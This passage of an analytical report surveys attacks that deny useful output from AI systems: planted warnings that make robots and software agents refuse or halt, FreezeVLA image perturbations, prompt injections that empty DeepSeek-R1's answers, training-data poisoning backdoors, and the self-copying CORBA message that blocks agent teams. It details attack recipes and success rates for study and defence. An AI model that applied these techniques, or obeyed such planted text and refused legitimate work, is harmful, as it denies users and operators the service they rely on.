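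Making the model generally more cautious doesn't help either. *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface* (2026) studies the same problem in software agents, which refuse legitimate work when they encounter planted risk warnings. Instructing the agents to put caution first increased these refusals, most of all in models that had resisted the warnings well without that instruction.

Avoiding the trade-off requires giving the system information that differs between true and false warnings. Steinberg and Gal recommend checking the speaker's voice before transcription, using hardware interlocks, or having a separate safety classifier judge the warning, but they tested none of these. They also did not test training a model on false alarms, which they expect would require new data for each deployment and might make the model less responsive to real hazards. Their evidence for the trade-off is therefore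 limited to prompts, and a robot with better hardware might avoid it.

A second sensor helps only if the attacker can't control it too. In another of Dorzhiev's tests, false readings from a laser range sensor showed obstacles on every side, and the robot stopped in all 30 runs. It also stopped in all 30 runs when the false readings left the path ahead clear. This attack is much harder than playing a sound because it requires access to the robot's internal messages, which would be enough to drive the robot directly.

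### Removing the safety training

Steinberg and Gal found that abliteration did not reduce how often Qwen made a hard stop, on average. Abliteration edits a model's parameters to remove the internal directions associated with refusing requests, so it should make robots harder to stop if safety training causes them to stop. Averaged over the tests, the edited model made a hard stop in 14.5% of trials and the ordinary one in 13.8%.

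In Qwen, at least, the attack doesn't seem to need the part of safety alignment responsible for refusals. This counts against a common reading, found in the survey *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026), that the attack exploits the model's own safety alignment. Steinberg and Gal conclude that the weakness comes from a broader habit of following instructions, which a model acquires before safety training and which safety training reinforces.

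The test can't show that safety training in general is irrelevant. Refusing to help with a crime and halting for a child are different behaviours, so removing the first may not affect the second. The test also covers only one model.

Abliteration is not a remedy. Under most of the defensive prompts, the edited model was disruptive in 65–95% of trials with no attack and responded to none of the genuine hazards. Subtracting such a high baseline makes the attack look nearly harmless, because a model that is already disruptive in 95% of trials can get at most five points worse. With the camera rule, the edited model's disruption rate was 33 points lower under attack than without it, which reflects its erratic behavior more than any resistance to false warnings.

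### FreezeVLA: altered images that paralyse a robot

An attacker can also halt a robot through its camera. *FreezeVLA* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) targets vision-language-action models, which take a picture and an instruction and output tokens that software converts directly into movements. One token marks the end of a movement or tells the robot to do nothing. FreezeVLA changes the picture slightly so that the model produces this token whatever the instruction.

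The attacker doesn't know the user's instruction, so the picture has to work with instructions it was not tuned on. The search starts with 20 sample instructions and alternates between two steps:

1. Replace influential words in the instructions with synonyms, and keep each change that makes freezing less likely.
2. Adjust the pixels to make freezing more likely across all 20 of these harder instructions.

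In symbols, the search looks for the altered picture *x′* that achieves

max over *x′* of min over *p*₁ … *p*₂₀ of Σ log Pr(freeze | *x′*, *pᵢ*)

where the *pᵢ* are the reworded instructions and no pixel value may move by more than 4/255 of its range. Wang and colleagues ran 100 rounds of pixel changes and tested the pictures on four sets of simulated tasks for robot arms. The share of pictures that froze the robot was:

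| Model | Random noise | Tuned on one instruction | Tuned on 20 instructions | FreezeVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpatialVLA | 0% | 20% | 70% | 73% |
| OpenVLA | 8% | 17% | 93% | 95% |
| π₀ | 0% | 3% | 49% | 60% |

FreezeVLA's average attack success rate is 76.2%. Most of the gain comes from using many instructions, while swapping in synonyms adds only 2 to 11 percentage points. Success also depends heavily on how much the attack can change the image. On SpatialVLA, the attack was almost useless with a limit of 1/255, but its success rate rose above 95% at 8/255.

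A FreezeVLA attacker needs the model's internal parameters and a way to put altered pixels into the camera feed, whereas a spoken warning takes only a loudspeaker and ordinary words. FreezeVLA was tested only in simulation, so it is unknown whether a printed picture seen through a real lens would also freeze a robot. Once a FreezeVLA attack works, it tends to last, because a robot that doesn't move keeps seeing the same scene. It may also go unnoticed for longer than a spoken warning, since a frozen arm can look like one that has finished its job.

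The survey *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* treats both attacks as a denial of action without extra computation, and another survey, *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026), lists both as attacks on a robot's availability. FreezeVLA is a borderline case under the working definition. Useful output collapses while computation stays about the same, but the altered pixels have no meaning to a person, and the attack depends on how one particular model responds to them. Blurring or compressing the camera image might therefore weaken FreezeVLA, as it slightly weakened the altered photographs that set off safety filters, but cleaning up the audio would only make a false warning easier to transcribe.

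## Reasoning models that think and return no answer

FreezeVLA halts a robot arm by making its model output one particular token. A reasoning model also needs a particular token to get to its answer. It writes intermediate reasoning, then a token that marks the end of the reasoning, and then its final answer. Two papers from 2025 describe planted text that interferes with this token in DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. The user gets either an empty answer or reasoning that breaks off before the result.

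### Two fields and a marker

The model writes the reasoning and the answer as one stream of tokens. The provider's software splits the stream at the marker between them and returns the parts in separate fields, which DeepSeek names "reasoning_content" and "content". An application that needs only the answer reads "content". If the marker never appears, the whole stream goes into "reasoning_content" and the application shows a blank, even though the model has done the usual amount of computation.

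Reasoning models can also return no answer when nobody is attacking them. Developers often cap the number of tokens a model may write, and on some services the cap includes reasoning. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Reasoning models*, a model can reach the cap before it writes any visible text, and the developer still pays for the reasoning. OpenAI recommends leaving room for at least 25,000 tokens at first. A response that reaches the cap should have the status "incomplete", but the forum post *Empty incomplete_details from GPT-5 with max_output_tokens* describes a response that was cut short by a 200-token cap and still marked complete. An operator who sees blank answers therefore can't assume that they were caused by an attack.

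### Arithmetic that produces an empty answer

Cui, Hooi and colleagues (2025) found the fault in R1 while testing, in *Process or Result?*, whether models notice mistakes in reasoning text presented as their own earlier thoughts. On some word problems, R1 reasoned and then stopped without answering.

*Token-Efficient Prompt Injection Attack* (Cui, Cai and Wang, 2025) turned this into a "reasoning interruption attack", in which the attacker appends text to an application's normal prompt. By the paper's definition, the attack succeeds if the application then fails to deliver a final result for its task, for instance because the answer is empty. Whether an answer would have been correct doesn't affect whether the attack counts as a success.

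They found attack texts with a simple search:

1. Write an arithmetic problem with two random numbers.
2. Let R1 solve it, and copy the reasoning.
3. Send the copied reasoning back to R1 as a new prompt.
4. Keep the text if the answer field comes back empty, and otherwise try again.

This took 1.25 tries on average, with two calls to R1 per try. The researchers collected 25 texts for each of the four arithmetic operations. The texts averaged about 2,600 tokens for subtraction and 6,900 for division, so another language model compressed them to about 60% of their length. It kept the parts where R1 checked itself or stated a result and dropped repeated calculation.

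R1 then received each text three times. The compressed subtraction texts produced an empty answer in 49 of 75 trials (65%), a higher rate than before compression. Multiplication and division texts lost much of their effect. With the strongest compression, to 48% of the original length, multiplication texts produced one only a third of the time.

These rates are weak evidence of how the attack would work on a real application, because the tests sent the attack text without a user's question. The researchers argued that a short question would have little effect beside such a long text. Cui and Zuo (2025), in *Practical Reasoning Interruption Attacks on Reasoning Large Language Models*, later tested this with a version compressed by hand to 723 tokens, which reliably stopped R1 when sent alone but failed when an ordinary question came before it. They concluded that the planted text has to exceed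 a certain length to work in practice.

Cui and Zuo also corrected the explanation of the fault. Cui and colleagues had suspected that R1 wrote the marker too early, so that its answer ended up in the reasoning field. Three experiments point to a missing marker instead:

- When the marker does come early, R1's reasoning breaks off and continues in the answer field. In the empty-answer fault, the reasoning runs to its full length.
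- A tight limit on the answer hardly changes the length of the text in the reasoning field, so that text isn't a displaced answer.
- Asked to continue from the end of the stalled reasoning, R1 writes nothing. With the marker added at that point, it writes a normal answer.

The last result is the most convincing because adding one token restores the answer. It also suggests that the provider's software could fix the problem by adding the marker whenever a response ends without one. Cui and colleagues had found another fix, in which the application starts R1's reply with a single space, after which R1 generally answers normally.

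### Reasoning that overflows into the answer

Cui and Zuo based their own attack on the early marker, and it needs only 109 tokens. The planted text leads R1 to write the marker almost as soon as it starts reasoning. R1 then keeps reasoning, but the software now puts this reasoning in the answer field. Cui and Zuo call this reasoning token overflow.

Overflow alone would only bury the answer under a lot of rambling. It removes the answer because, in early 2025, DeepSeek's length limit applied to the answer field and not to the reasoning field. Let *r* be the full length of the reasoning, *k* the part that comes before the marker, *a* the length of the answer and *m* the limit. The user gets the complete answer only if

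(*r* − *k*) + *a* ≤ *m*

Normally *k* equals *r*, so the answer only has to fit within the limit by itself. In the following invented example, R1 needs 900 tokens of reasoning and 60 tokens for the answer, and the attack forces the marker after 30 tokens:

| Case | Limit on answer | Reasoning field | Answer field | Answer arrives | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 400 | 900 | 60 | yes | 960 |
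| Overflow | 400 | 30 | 400 | no | 430 |
| Overflow | 1,000 | 30 | 930 | yes, at the end | 960 |
| Overflow and a hard problem | 1,000 | 30 | 1,000 | no | 1,030 |

With a limit of 400, R1's reasoning spills into the field and fills it, so the software cuts R1 off before it states a result. With a limit of 1,000, R1 has room to finish its answer. To exhaust the higher limit, the attacker plants a vague, difficult problem that prolongs the reasoning. Cui and Zuo used one from cryptography.

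The researchers tested the attack on 150 questions, 50 each from general-knowledge, school maths and algebra sets, using DeepSeek's own service and a copy of R1 on the Volcano Engine platform. They measured success in three ways. Basic success means the overflow began early, usually within 50 tokens. Perfect success means the answer field filled to within 20 tokens of its limit. Fundamental success, the measure that matters to the user, means the correct answer appeared nowhere in the answer field.

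Fundamental success averaged 96.33% under the best conditions. Cui and Zuo calculate this figure over all the questions, including any that R1 would have got wrong without an attack. The resulting error should be small on school maths but may be larger on the general-knowledge questions. Token limits mattered less than the worked example suggests, because reasoning sometimes filled the whole field even with a limit of 5,000 tokens.

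The attacker has to know who is running the model. DeepSeek's service responded to one marker, while the copies on Volcano Engine and Tencent Yuanbao responded to another.

### Computing cost and possible repairs

Both papers measure the resources an attack needs by the length of the planted text, and neither compares R1's total computation with and without that text. When the attack produces an empty answer, R1 reads a few thousand extra tokens, which takes little computation, and then writes a full run of reasoning. The computing ratio *c* is probably not far above 1, unless the planted arithmetic takes much more reasoning than the user's question.

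For overflow, *c* depends on the token limit. In the table, the attack with a limit of 400 tokens uses less than half the normal computation because the software stops R1 early. If the hard problem filled a limit of 4,000, the attack would use about four times the normal amount. That increase is modest compared with those from attacks that only lengthen reasoning, such as the backdoor in *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model* (2025), which is designed to make the model reason forever.

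Both attacks can remove nearly all useful output at roughly normal cost, but they are borderline cases of semantic denial of service because neither depends purely on meaning. The arithmetic text is readable, but it works because it resembles R1's own reasoning, not because of what it claims. The overflow attack relies on a control marker, much as the Wikipedia editor relied on Anthropic's test string, and it also uses up a quota of answer tokens.

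DeepSeek has since changed the rule that made overflow so damaging. By April 2026, its documentation gave a single limit for reasoning and answer together, 32,000 tokens by default and 64,000 at most. The condition for a complete answer is now

*r* + *a* ≤ *m*

Moving the marker no longer pushes the answer over the limit. To do that, an attacker would have to prolong the reasoning to tens of thousands of tokens, which is ordinary resource exhaustion. Overflow could still put a long preamble before the answer and confuse software that expects a short reply.

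The documentation doesn't present this change as a security fix. Neither paper's ethics statement mentions telling DeepSeek about the fault, and there seems to be no public record of whether DeepSeek fixed the missing marker. Other hosts may limit the length of the reasoning and the answer separately. SiliconFlow, for example, describes a setting for each. Both attack papers tested only R1, so their success rates are historical, and whether the attacks work on later reasoning models is an open question.

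### Irrelevant sentences and wrong answers

Planted text can also disrupt a model's reasoning and lead it to give a confident but wrong answer. The best-known example is CatAttack, from *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM* (Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025). It adds an irrelevant sentence to a maths problem, such as a piece of trivia about cats.

Attacking a reasoning model directly is slow, so Rajeev and colleagues searched for attacks on DeepSeek-V3, a cheaper model that answers without long reasoning. One language model proposed additions to a problem, V3 tried to solve the altered problem, and another model judged the answer. The search started with 1,618 problems that V3 could solve and found additions that made it fail on 574. Of these, 114 also appeared to mislead the reasoning model R1. People then checked the altered problems and found that only 60% kept their original meaning, and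 that R1 was wrong on about 80% of those. That leaves roughly 55 problems, or 3% of the starting set.

The researchers selected three texts that could be added to any problem: a piece of financial advice, the trivia about cats, and a question suggesting a wrong number. They tested these on 225 problems. R1's error rate rose from 1.5% to 4.5%, and the error rate of a smaller model trained on R1's outputs rose to 8%, about 2.8 times its baseline.

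The threefold increase is less impressive than it sounds. It counts a problem as broken if any of the three additions led to an error, so R1 had three chances to fail. If R1 fails 1.5% of the time at random, the chance of at least one failure in three independent attempts is

1 − (1 − 0.015)³ ≈ 4.4%

That is almost the reported figure. Rajeev and colleagues calculated the baseline over ten runs per problem but don't explain whether it also allows for repeated chances. This doesn't affect the figures for single additions, which on R1 were 1.7, 1.0 and 2.0 times the baseline. If these results are in the same order as the paper's list of additions, the trivia about cats had no effect on R1 and multiplied the smaller model's errors by 1.24. In the abstract of this first version, from March 2025, Rajeev and colleagues claim that it more than doubles them.

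Even if these results are taken at face value, R1 still solved 95.5% of the problems, compared with 98.5% before, so *u* is 0.97. The additions had a larger effect on length, making R1's response more than twice as long as the original in 16% of cases. In one geometry problem, R1 wrote 16,420 tokens instead of 2,346, reached a contradiction, and then settled on the number that the added question had suggested.

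Older systems were far more fragile. *Did the Model Understand the Question?* (2018) added content-free phrases to questions for an early question-answering model. Four phrases built from words the model relied on too heavily reduced its accuracy from 33.5% to 3.3%, while phrases built from other words reduced it only to 27.1%.

Distracting text does more damage when it looks relevant. *DAGGER* (2026) adds unneeded facts to maths problems in Bengali, such as quantities that belong to another character in the story. On one set of problems, the accuracy of a small standard model, Qwen 2.5 with 3 billion parameters, fell from 53.7% to 13.0%, which gives a *u* of 0.24. Reasoning models held up better but still lost 14 to 20 percentage points, and they wrote about five times as many tokens as standard models. The problems were tests, not attacks, but an attacker who can add a sentence to a document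 could add an unneeded number as easily as a fact about cats.

A backdoor is behaviour that an attacker trains into a model and activates with a trigger. *To Think or Not to Think* (2025) describes one that makes a model skip its reasoning and answer immediately. With the trigger, a 7-billion-parameter version of R1 wrote 16 tokens instead of 1,567, which cut computation to about 1% of normal. The answer field was never empty, but the paper's examples show the model giving wrong answers.

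### When wrong answers become a loss of service

A wrong answer normally damages integrity, and the other answers remain useful. It becomes an availability problem when users can't tell which answers are wrong and so stop relying on any of them. Suppose a correct answer is worth *V*, acting on a wrong one costs *L*, and a share *e* of the answers is wrong. Using the answers unchecked is worthwhile only if

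*e* < *V* / (*V* + *L*)

If a wrong answer does 32 times as much harm as a right one does good, a model is worth using only when its error rate is below about 3%. CatAttack raised R1's error rate from 1.5% to 4.5%, so it would make the model unusable even though R1 still gets more than 95% of problems right. The value of *u* is 0.97 if we count correct answers, but 0 if we count answers that a sensible user would act on. The attack would hardly matter if a wrong answer did only as much harm as a right one does good.

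This calculation assumes that users know the error rate. Those who don't will keep using the system and act on its wrong answers, which is a loss of integrity. The loss of availability begins when they learn the error rate.

Checking the answers can keep the service useful if they are worth the effort. Substituting a number back into an equation takes seconds, but checking a long legal analysis may take as long as writing one.

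Reading the model's reasoning is an unreliable check. In the experiment that uncovered R1's empty answers, Cui and colleagues changed one digit in the result of a multiplication, making it wrong by six parts in a billion, and gave R1 the altered working as if it were the model's own earlier thoughts. R1 adopted the wrong product. On six word problems, R1, Kimi k1.5 and Doubao all accepted altered results, and telling Kimi and Doubao directly that the reasoning contained errors didn't help at all. OpenAI's o3-mini resisted in that test. The models were more likely to notice an error when more digits were wrong.

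Attackers can also train the mismatch into a model. *DecepChain* (2025) trains models to write plausible reasoning that leads to a wrong answer when a trigger is present. *MirageBackdoor* (2026) keeps the reasoning sound and corrupts only the answer, so a reader who finds no error in any step may still accept a wrong answer. In *Robust Answers, Fragile Logic* (2025), by contrast, slightly altered inputs led models to make mistakes such as dividing 20 by 3 and getting 5, yet still reach the correct final answer. A user who rejected every answer with faulty reasoning would therefore discard some correct ones.

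## Training data that makes a model produce gibberish

A backdoor can also leave the user with no usable text. In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published an experiment in which planting 250 documents in the training data made language models write gibberish whenever the prompt contained a particular trigger phrase. The models wrote normally without the phrase, so a test that didn't include it would not reveal the backdoor.

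Zhang, Rando and colleagues had introduced this backdoor a year earlier in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024). They suggested that a publisher could put the trigger on its web pages to keep any chatbot that retrieved them from writing anything meaningful. The trigger would work much like the test string that stopped Claude, except that an outsider would have chosen the string and trained the model to react to it.

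### How the experiment worked

A language model acquires most of its abilities in pretraining, when it learns to predict the next token in a large collection of text, much of it from public web pages. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) assumed that an attacker controls a fixed number of documents in that collection. Each poisoned document began with an excerpt of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. A model trained on such documents learns that almost any token can follow the trigger.

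The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using training compute efficiently. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the text. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice the usual amount of text, and ran every combination three times, which made 72 models.

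They measured gibberish by perplexity, the same quantity that filters use to find jumbled blocker documents, but applied it to what the model wrote. Each model continued 300 excerpts of ordinary text, once with the trigger added and once without:

increase = perplexity with trigger − perplexity without trigger

A perplexity of 200 means that the geometric mean of the tokens' probabilities was 1 in 200. Souly and colleagues counted an increase in perplexity of more than 50 as a successful attack because the text was noticeably worse by then. The perplexity of the control continuations, generated without the trigger, stayed low throughout.

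This measure doesn't count useful outputs directly, but sample continuations from the 13-billion-parameter model were unreadable mixtures of words and symbols. *u* must therefore have been close to 0 when the trigger was present. The study doesn't compare compute use.

### A fixed number instead of a fixed share

The attack worked on every model size with 250 poisoned documents but failed on all of them with 100. In the models trained with 250, perplexity had risen by more than 200 at the end of training.

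Earlier work had assumed that an attacker needs a certain share of the training data. Zhang and colleagues, for example, mostly used 0.1%. If that were necessary, larger models would be harder to poison, because they read more text. The 250 documents contained about 1,680 tokens each, or 420,000 in total, which gives:

| | Smallest model | Largest model |
|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 12 billion | 260 billion |
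| Poisoned share | 0.0035% | 0.00016% |
| Documents needed for a 0.0035% share | 250 | about 5,400 |
| Documents needed for a 0.1% share | about 7,100 | about 155,000 |

The largest model read almost 22 times as much text as the smallest, yet the same 250 documents were enough for both.

The number of poisoned documents needed was only roughly constant across model sizes. In Anthropic's published charts, the results for 500 documents overlap closely, with final increases of about 355 to 460. With 250 documents, the final increase was about 240 for the smallest model and at least 400 for the others. The smallest model started producing gibberish after seeing roughly 150 to 250 poisoned documents, while the two largest started after about 100 to 125. Larger models therefore seem to need slightly fewer. The attack with 100 documents also seems to have only narrowly failed, so it is a poor guide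 to how much poison is safe.

Souly and colleagues point out that larger models learn more from each example, which may offset the dilution. Another likely reason is that ordinary text seldom contains the trigger, so training on more of it does little to undo what the model learned from the poisoned documents.

Poison that damages a model's writing in general behaves differently. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much worse models became at predicting clean text, with no trigger involved. The relative increase in perplexity approximately followed

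Δ ≈ *C* × ε^*a*

where ε is the poisoned share and *C* and *a* depend on the model and how long it has trained. If *a* were 1, diluting the same poison 22-fold would reduce the damage 22-fold. An attacker who wants to spoil a model for everyone therefore has to keep up with the growth of training data, but one who wants to spoil it for a single phrase apparently does not.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They taught GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, to answer in German when it saw a trigger. The attack passed 80% success with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the whole set contained 1,000 examples or 100,000. They fitted the formula

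success rate = (2/*n*)^(0.9^β)

where *n* is the size of the set and β the number of poisoned examples. By this formula, a hundredfold increase in *n* requires only about five more poisoned examples. The printed constants are too rounded to predict the total reliably, and the researchers warn that other formulas could fit equally well. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) even found that diluting poisoned fine-tuning data can strengthen its effect in small open models.

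### Does the backdoor survive later training?

The models in the main experiment had only been pretrained. Companies that sell chatbots train them further on example answers, and often on pairs of better and worse replies. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the gibberish backdoor survives this further training, and they call earlier findings on the question inconclusive.

Further training almost removed the German backdoor from a model with 6.9 billion parameters. But that training included 2,000 German questions with English answers, which directly targeted the unwanted behaviour. A developer who doesn't know what a backdoor does can't prepare such examples.

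The best evidence on gibberish comes from Zhang and colleagues, who poisoned models of up to 7 billion parameters and then put them through both kinds of later training. When prompts contained the trigger, the models still answered up to 100% of them with gibberish. The backdoor also survived when only 0.001% of the 100 billion training tokens were poisoned. That is about a million tokens, only 2.4 times as many as in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. However, Zhang and colleagues wrote their poisoned documents as conversations between a user and an assistant, which may have helped the backdoor carry over to a chatbot.

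Evidence is mixed on whether later training removes other backdoors. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) cites research in which backdoors resisted several standard kinds of safety training. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that clean training on pairs of replies deactivated a backdoor planted in the previous fine-tuning stage.

Souly and colleagues also leave open whether more complex behaviour needs more documents. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, poisoned the pretraining of models with up to 4 billion parameters and then trained them to work as agents. Their backdoor, which made an agent issue a malicious command, survived all the later training and grew stronger with model size. But with a rare string as the trigger, 2,500 documents produced the command at least once in 32 attempts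 for only 1.4% of prompts. This result, from a single training run, shows that 250 documents are not enough for every backdoor. It doesn't show whether the harder behaviour or the additional training kept the rate low.

The third limit is model size. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that 13 billion parameters is far below the size of the leading models, and that teaching a model to write gibberish doesn't prove that the same number of documents could teach it to steal data. Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the 250-document experiment on a larger model.

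### Getting the documents into the training data

Publishing 250 pages doesn't put 250 documents into a company's training data. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the chances for text that an attacker posts in the comment sections of other people's websites. They simulated the posts on stored copies of web pages. About 3.4% of the pages had comments, 71.9% of the posts on those pages survived conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of the survivors passed the usual language and quality filters:

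0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

At this rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 documents through. Most of those pages have no comment section, so an attacker who could skip them would need only about 6,300 posts. Graf and colleagues think automated software could handle even the larger number.

Their simulated posts were short questions and answers in normal English, and gibberish would probably do worse. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting web text with a language model before training removed the gibberish attack but preserved about two-thirds of planted false claims. The constant-number finding therefore means the attack is easier only for someone who can get gibberish past the developer's data preparation.

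Anthropic used a similar argument to justify publishing. It argued that attackers mainly struggle to get any text into a training set, and that knowing the exact number of documents needed helps them little. Defenders also have an advantage because they can inspect the data and the finished model after the attacker has chosen the poison.

### Poisoning that makes a model write without stopping

Poisoned training data can also cause resource exhaustion. Gao, Pang and colleagues (2024) call their version of this attack P-DoS in *Denial-of-Service Poisoning Attacks on Large Language Models*. They first tried asking seven models for extremely long outputs, but the average reply stayed below 2,000 tokens. They concluded that the longest answers in a model's fine-tuning data limit the length of its outputs.

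Gao and colleagues removed that limit with one example. They fine-tuned GPT-4o through OpenAI's public service on nine clean examples and one repetitive answer of the maximum length. The model then wrote 16,384 tokens, the most the service allowed, every time they asked it to repeat something. A version fine-tuned on ten clean examples wrote 489 on average. Judging by output length, the computing ratio *c* for these requests is therefore roughly 34. The quality and length of answers to ordinary questions hardly changed.

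An attacker who also controls the training method can make any request containing a trigger produce endless output. A model normally stops by writing an end-of-text token, so the attacker trains it on the poisoned examples to minimise

loss = ordinary training loss + λ × average log *p*(end)

where *p*(end) is the probability of that token at each position and λ sets how strongly the training suppresses it. With 1% of the examples poisoned, the trigger made the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 write 16,384 tokens instead of about 135.

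Resource exhaustion and semantic denial of service are more alike in agents. Gao and colleagues trained one agent to issue a command to wait for more than a day when the trigger appeared, and it did so in at least 90% of tests. A waiting agent uses almost no computing power, so the loss of useful output has little to do with exhausted hardware.

### What the operator can repair

An operator can delete a blocker document after finding it, or clear the conversation if an agent keeps refusing. Clearing the context also stops a backdoored model from producing gibberish, but the backdoor remains in the model's parameters, so any new web page, email or message that contains the trigger will bring the gibberish back. The fault is also in the parameters when fine-tuning teaches a safety filter to reject harmless requests.

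An operator who knows the trigger can use software to remove it from everything the model reads, which works if the trigger is a rare string that nobody needs. Hu and colleagues also tested a trigger that occurs naturally, a company's name in a file path. With 0.1% of the training data poisoned, it set off the backdoor in their largest model on 92.7% of prompts, including prompts with paths that never appeared in the poisoned documents. Removing such a name from every request would make the system less useful.

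Finding an unknown trigger is difficult. Zhang and colleagues could not distinguish poisoned models from clean ones by the perplexity of their normal output. Souly and colleagues found that adding the German backdoor changed a model's scores on eight standard tests by at most one percentage point. Strings that resembled the trigger seldom activated the backdoor, so a near guess would probably reveal nothing. The operator's best clue may be the gibberish itself, because people notice it much more readily than a plausible refusal, and the prompt that caused it must contain the trigger.

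Usually only the company that trained the model can repair it permanently. If the poison entered during fine-tuning, the company can return to an earlier version. If it entered during pretraining, Graf and colleagues warn that the company may have to retrain the model from scratch. More training on clean text weakened the German backdoor, but only approximately logarithmically, so each further reduction took much more training than the last. An operator who rents the model can switch to another, but one trained on the same web pages may have the same backdoor.

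## A message that blocks a network of agents

An attacker can stop a whole team of agents with a single message, without poisoning any model's training data. The message, called CORBA (Contagious Recursive Blocking Attack), makes each agent repeat it and send it on until the agents do little else. The preprint, *CORBA* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2025), presented the attack as a way to reduce availability and waste computing power. The final version (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026), published in the Findings of ACL, a conference on language processing, calls the damage "denial of collaboration", meaning that the agents keep running and exchanging messages that no longer help with the task.

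Self-copying messages existed before CORBA. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) credits Lee and Tiwari with describing "prompt infection" in 2024, in which planted instructions make every agent that receives them pass them on. A self-copying message usually carries some other harmful command, but CORBA doesn't need one because the copying itself keeps the agents from working.

### How the message keeps going

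Zhou and colleagues model a multi-agent system as a directed graph. Each agent is a point, and an arrow from one agent to another means the first may send messages to the second. The attacker gets the message into one agent, called the entry agent. The rest of the attack depends on two properties of the message.

The message sustains itself because the agent's reply repeats it, and the agent reads that reply on its next turn. The message is also contagious, because the reply tells the agent to send the complete message to every agent it can write to. Since the message refers to itself, each full copy includes the instruction to make full copies, as in a chain letter, so the tenth agent can receive the same text as the first.

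Call the time of the attack *t*₀ and the blocking reply *R*. The system is in a state of denial of collaboration if

for every agent *a* reachable from the entry agent, there is a finite delay δₐ ≥ 0 such that *a*'s output is *R* at every time *t* ≥ *t*₀ + δₐ

The condition is that every agent the message can reach eventually becomes blocked and stays blocked. Most of the experiments didn't meet this strict condition. In the main test, the message blocked every agent in every run for only two of the 24 combinations of model, framework and team size.

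### Four agents in a chain

Suppose a planner (A), a researcher (B), a writer (C) and a checker (D) work in a chain, and each can exchange messages only with its neighbours. A opens a web page that contains the message. If every copy works and takes one turn to arrive, the attack goes as follows:

| Turn | Agents repeating the message | Agents still working | Copies sent to neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
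| 1 | A | B, C, D | 1 |
| 2 | A, B | C, D | 3 |
| 3 | A, B, C | D | 5 |
| 4 | A, B, C, D | none | 6 |

D is three links from A, so its delay is three turns. From turn 4 on, the agents send six copies per turn for as long as the software runs them.

Clearing B's context on turn 5 does almost nothing, because A and C send B the message again. The operator has to clear all four agents together or cut the links between them before clearing them. This failure is therefore harder to repair than the one caused by Anthropic's test string, where resetting a single conversation was enough if the agent didn't return to the page.

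### What the researchers measured

Zhou and colleagues built their teams with AutoGen and Camel, two open-source toolkits for multi-agent systems. In the main test, teams of three, five or ten agents shared one conversation in which everyone could read every message. Other tests restricted who could write to whom by arranging the agents in a chain, cycle, tree, star (one central agent linked to all the others) or random network. In the final tests, six agents talked freely. The main models were GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen2.5-7B, which are all old now.

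For comparison, the researchers used an ordinary prompt injection that orders an agent to keep repeating its last action and to ask the other agents to do the same. This simpler attack doesn't contain a complete copy of itself.

The main measure is the proportional attack success rate, the share of agents that were blocked. The researchers also counted the turns until this share peaked. Their formula for this count requires every agent to be blocked, which rarely happened, so the reported figures must follow the looser description in the text.

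Neither measure shows whether the team finished its task. In the chain above, blocking only A and B would give a rate of 50%, but the writer would have no research, so the team would produce nothing useful. In a team of ten agents that work on a question in parallel and then vote, a 70% success rate would leave three agents unblocked, and they might still give the answer. The ratio *u* from the working definition is therefore unknown for CORBA.

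### The claim of 85%

Zhou and colleagues report an average success rate of 85% on the two toolkits. The table of results for shared conversations doesn't support that figure. Averaging its cells gives:

| Agents in the team | CORBA | Simpler attack |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 84% | 80% |
| 5 | 81% | 73% |
| 10 | 68% | 47% |
| All 24 combinations | 77.5% | 66.5% |

The tests with restricted links average 83%, so adding them doesn't raise the overall figure to 85% either. The claim may include the free conversations, in which CORBA blocked nearly all the agents within 20 turns.

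CORBA's lead over the simpler attack, 11 percentage points, is also smaller than the headline result suggests. In a shared conversation, all the agents see the planted text anyway, so an attack gains less from being contagious. The lead grows with team size, from 4 points with three agents to about 20 with ten.

The choice of models affects this comparison a lot. The preprint tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, which the final version replaced with Qwen2.5-7B. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, CORBA did worse than the simpler attack in all six combinations. In AutoGen teams of five, it blocked 22% of the agents, compared with 74% for the simpler attack. With GPT-3.5 Turbo's results in place of Qwen's, the averages would be 71% and 68%. The final version doesn't explain the substitution. The researchers may have wanted a newer model, but anyone who reads only the final version will think CORBA's advantage is more consistent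 than it is.

The speed results in this test provide little information about the models, because CORBA reached its peak after 1.6, 1.8 and 1.9 turns for the three team sizes with every model and both toolkits. These figures are close to 2 − 1/*n* for a team of *n*, as would be expected if the attack took one turn when the randomly chosen entry agent spoke first and two turns otherwise.

### How the shape of the network affects the spread

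CORBA's advantage is much clearer when agents can write only to their neighbours. In a chain of agents running GPT-4o-mini, it blocked 88%, compared with 43% for the simpler attack. The averages over the four models are:

| Network | CORBA | Simpler attack | Entry agent and its neighbours | Turns to CORBA's peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 83% | 45% | 44% | 6.0 |
| Cycle | 89% | 54% | 50% | 4.9 |
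| Tree | 78% | 46% | 44% | 5.9 |
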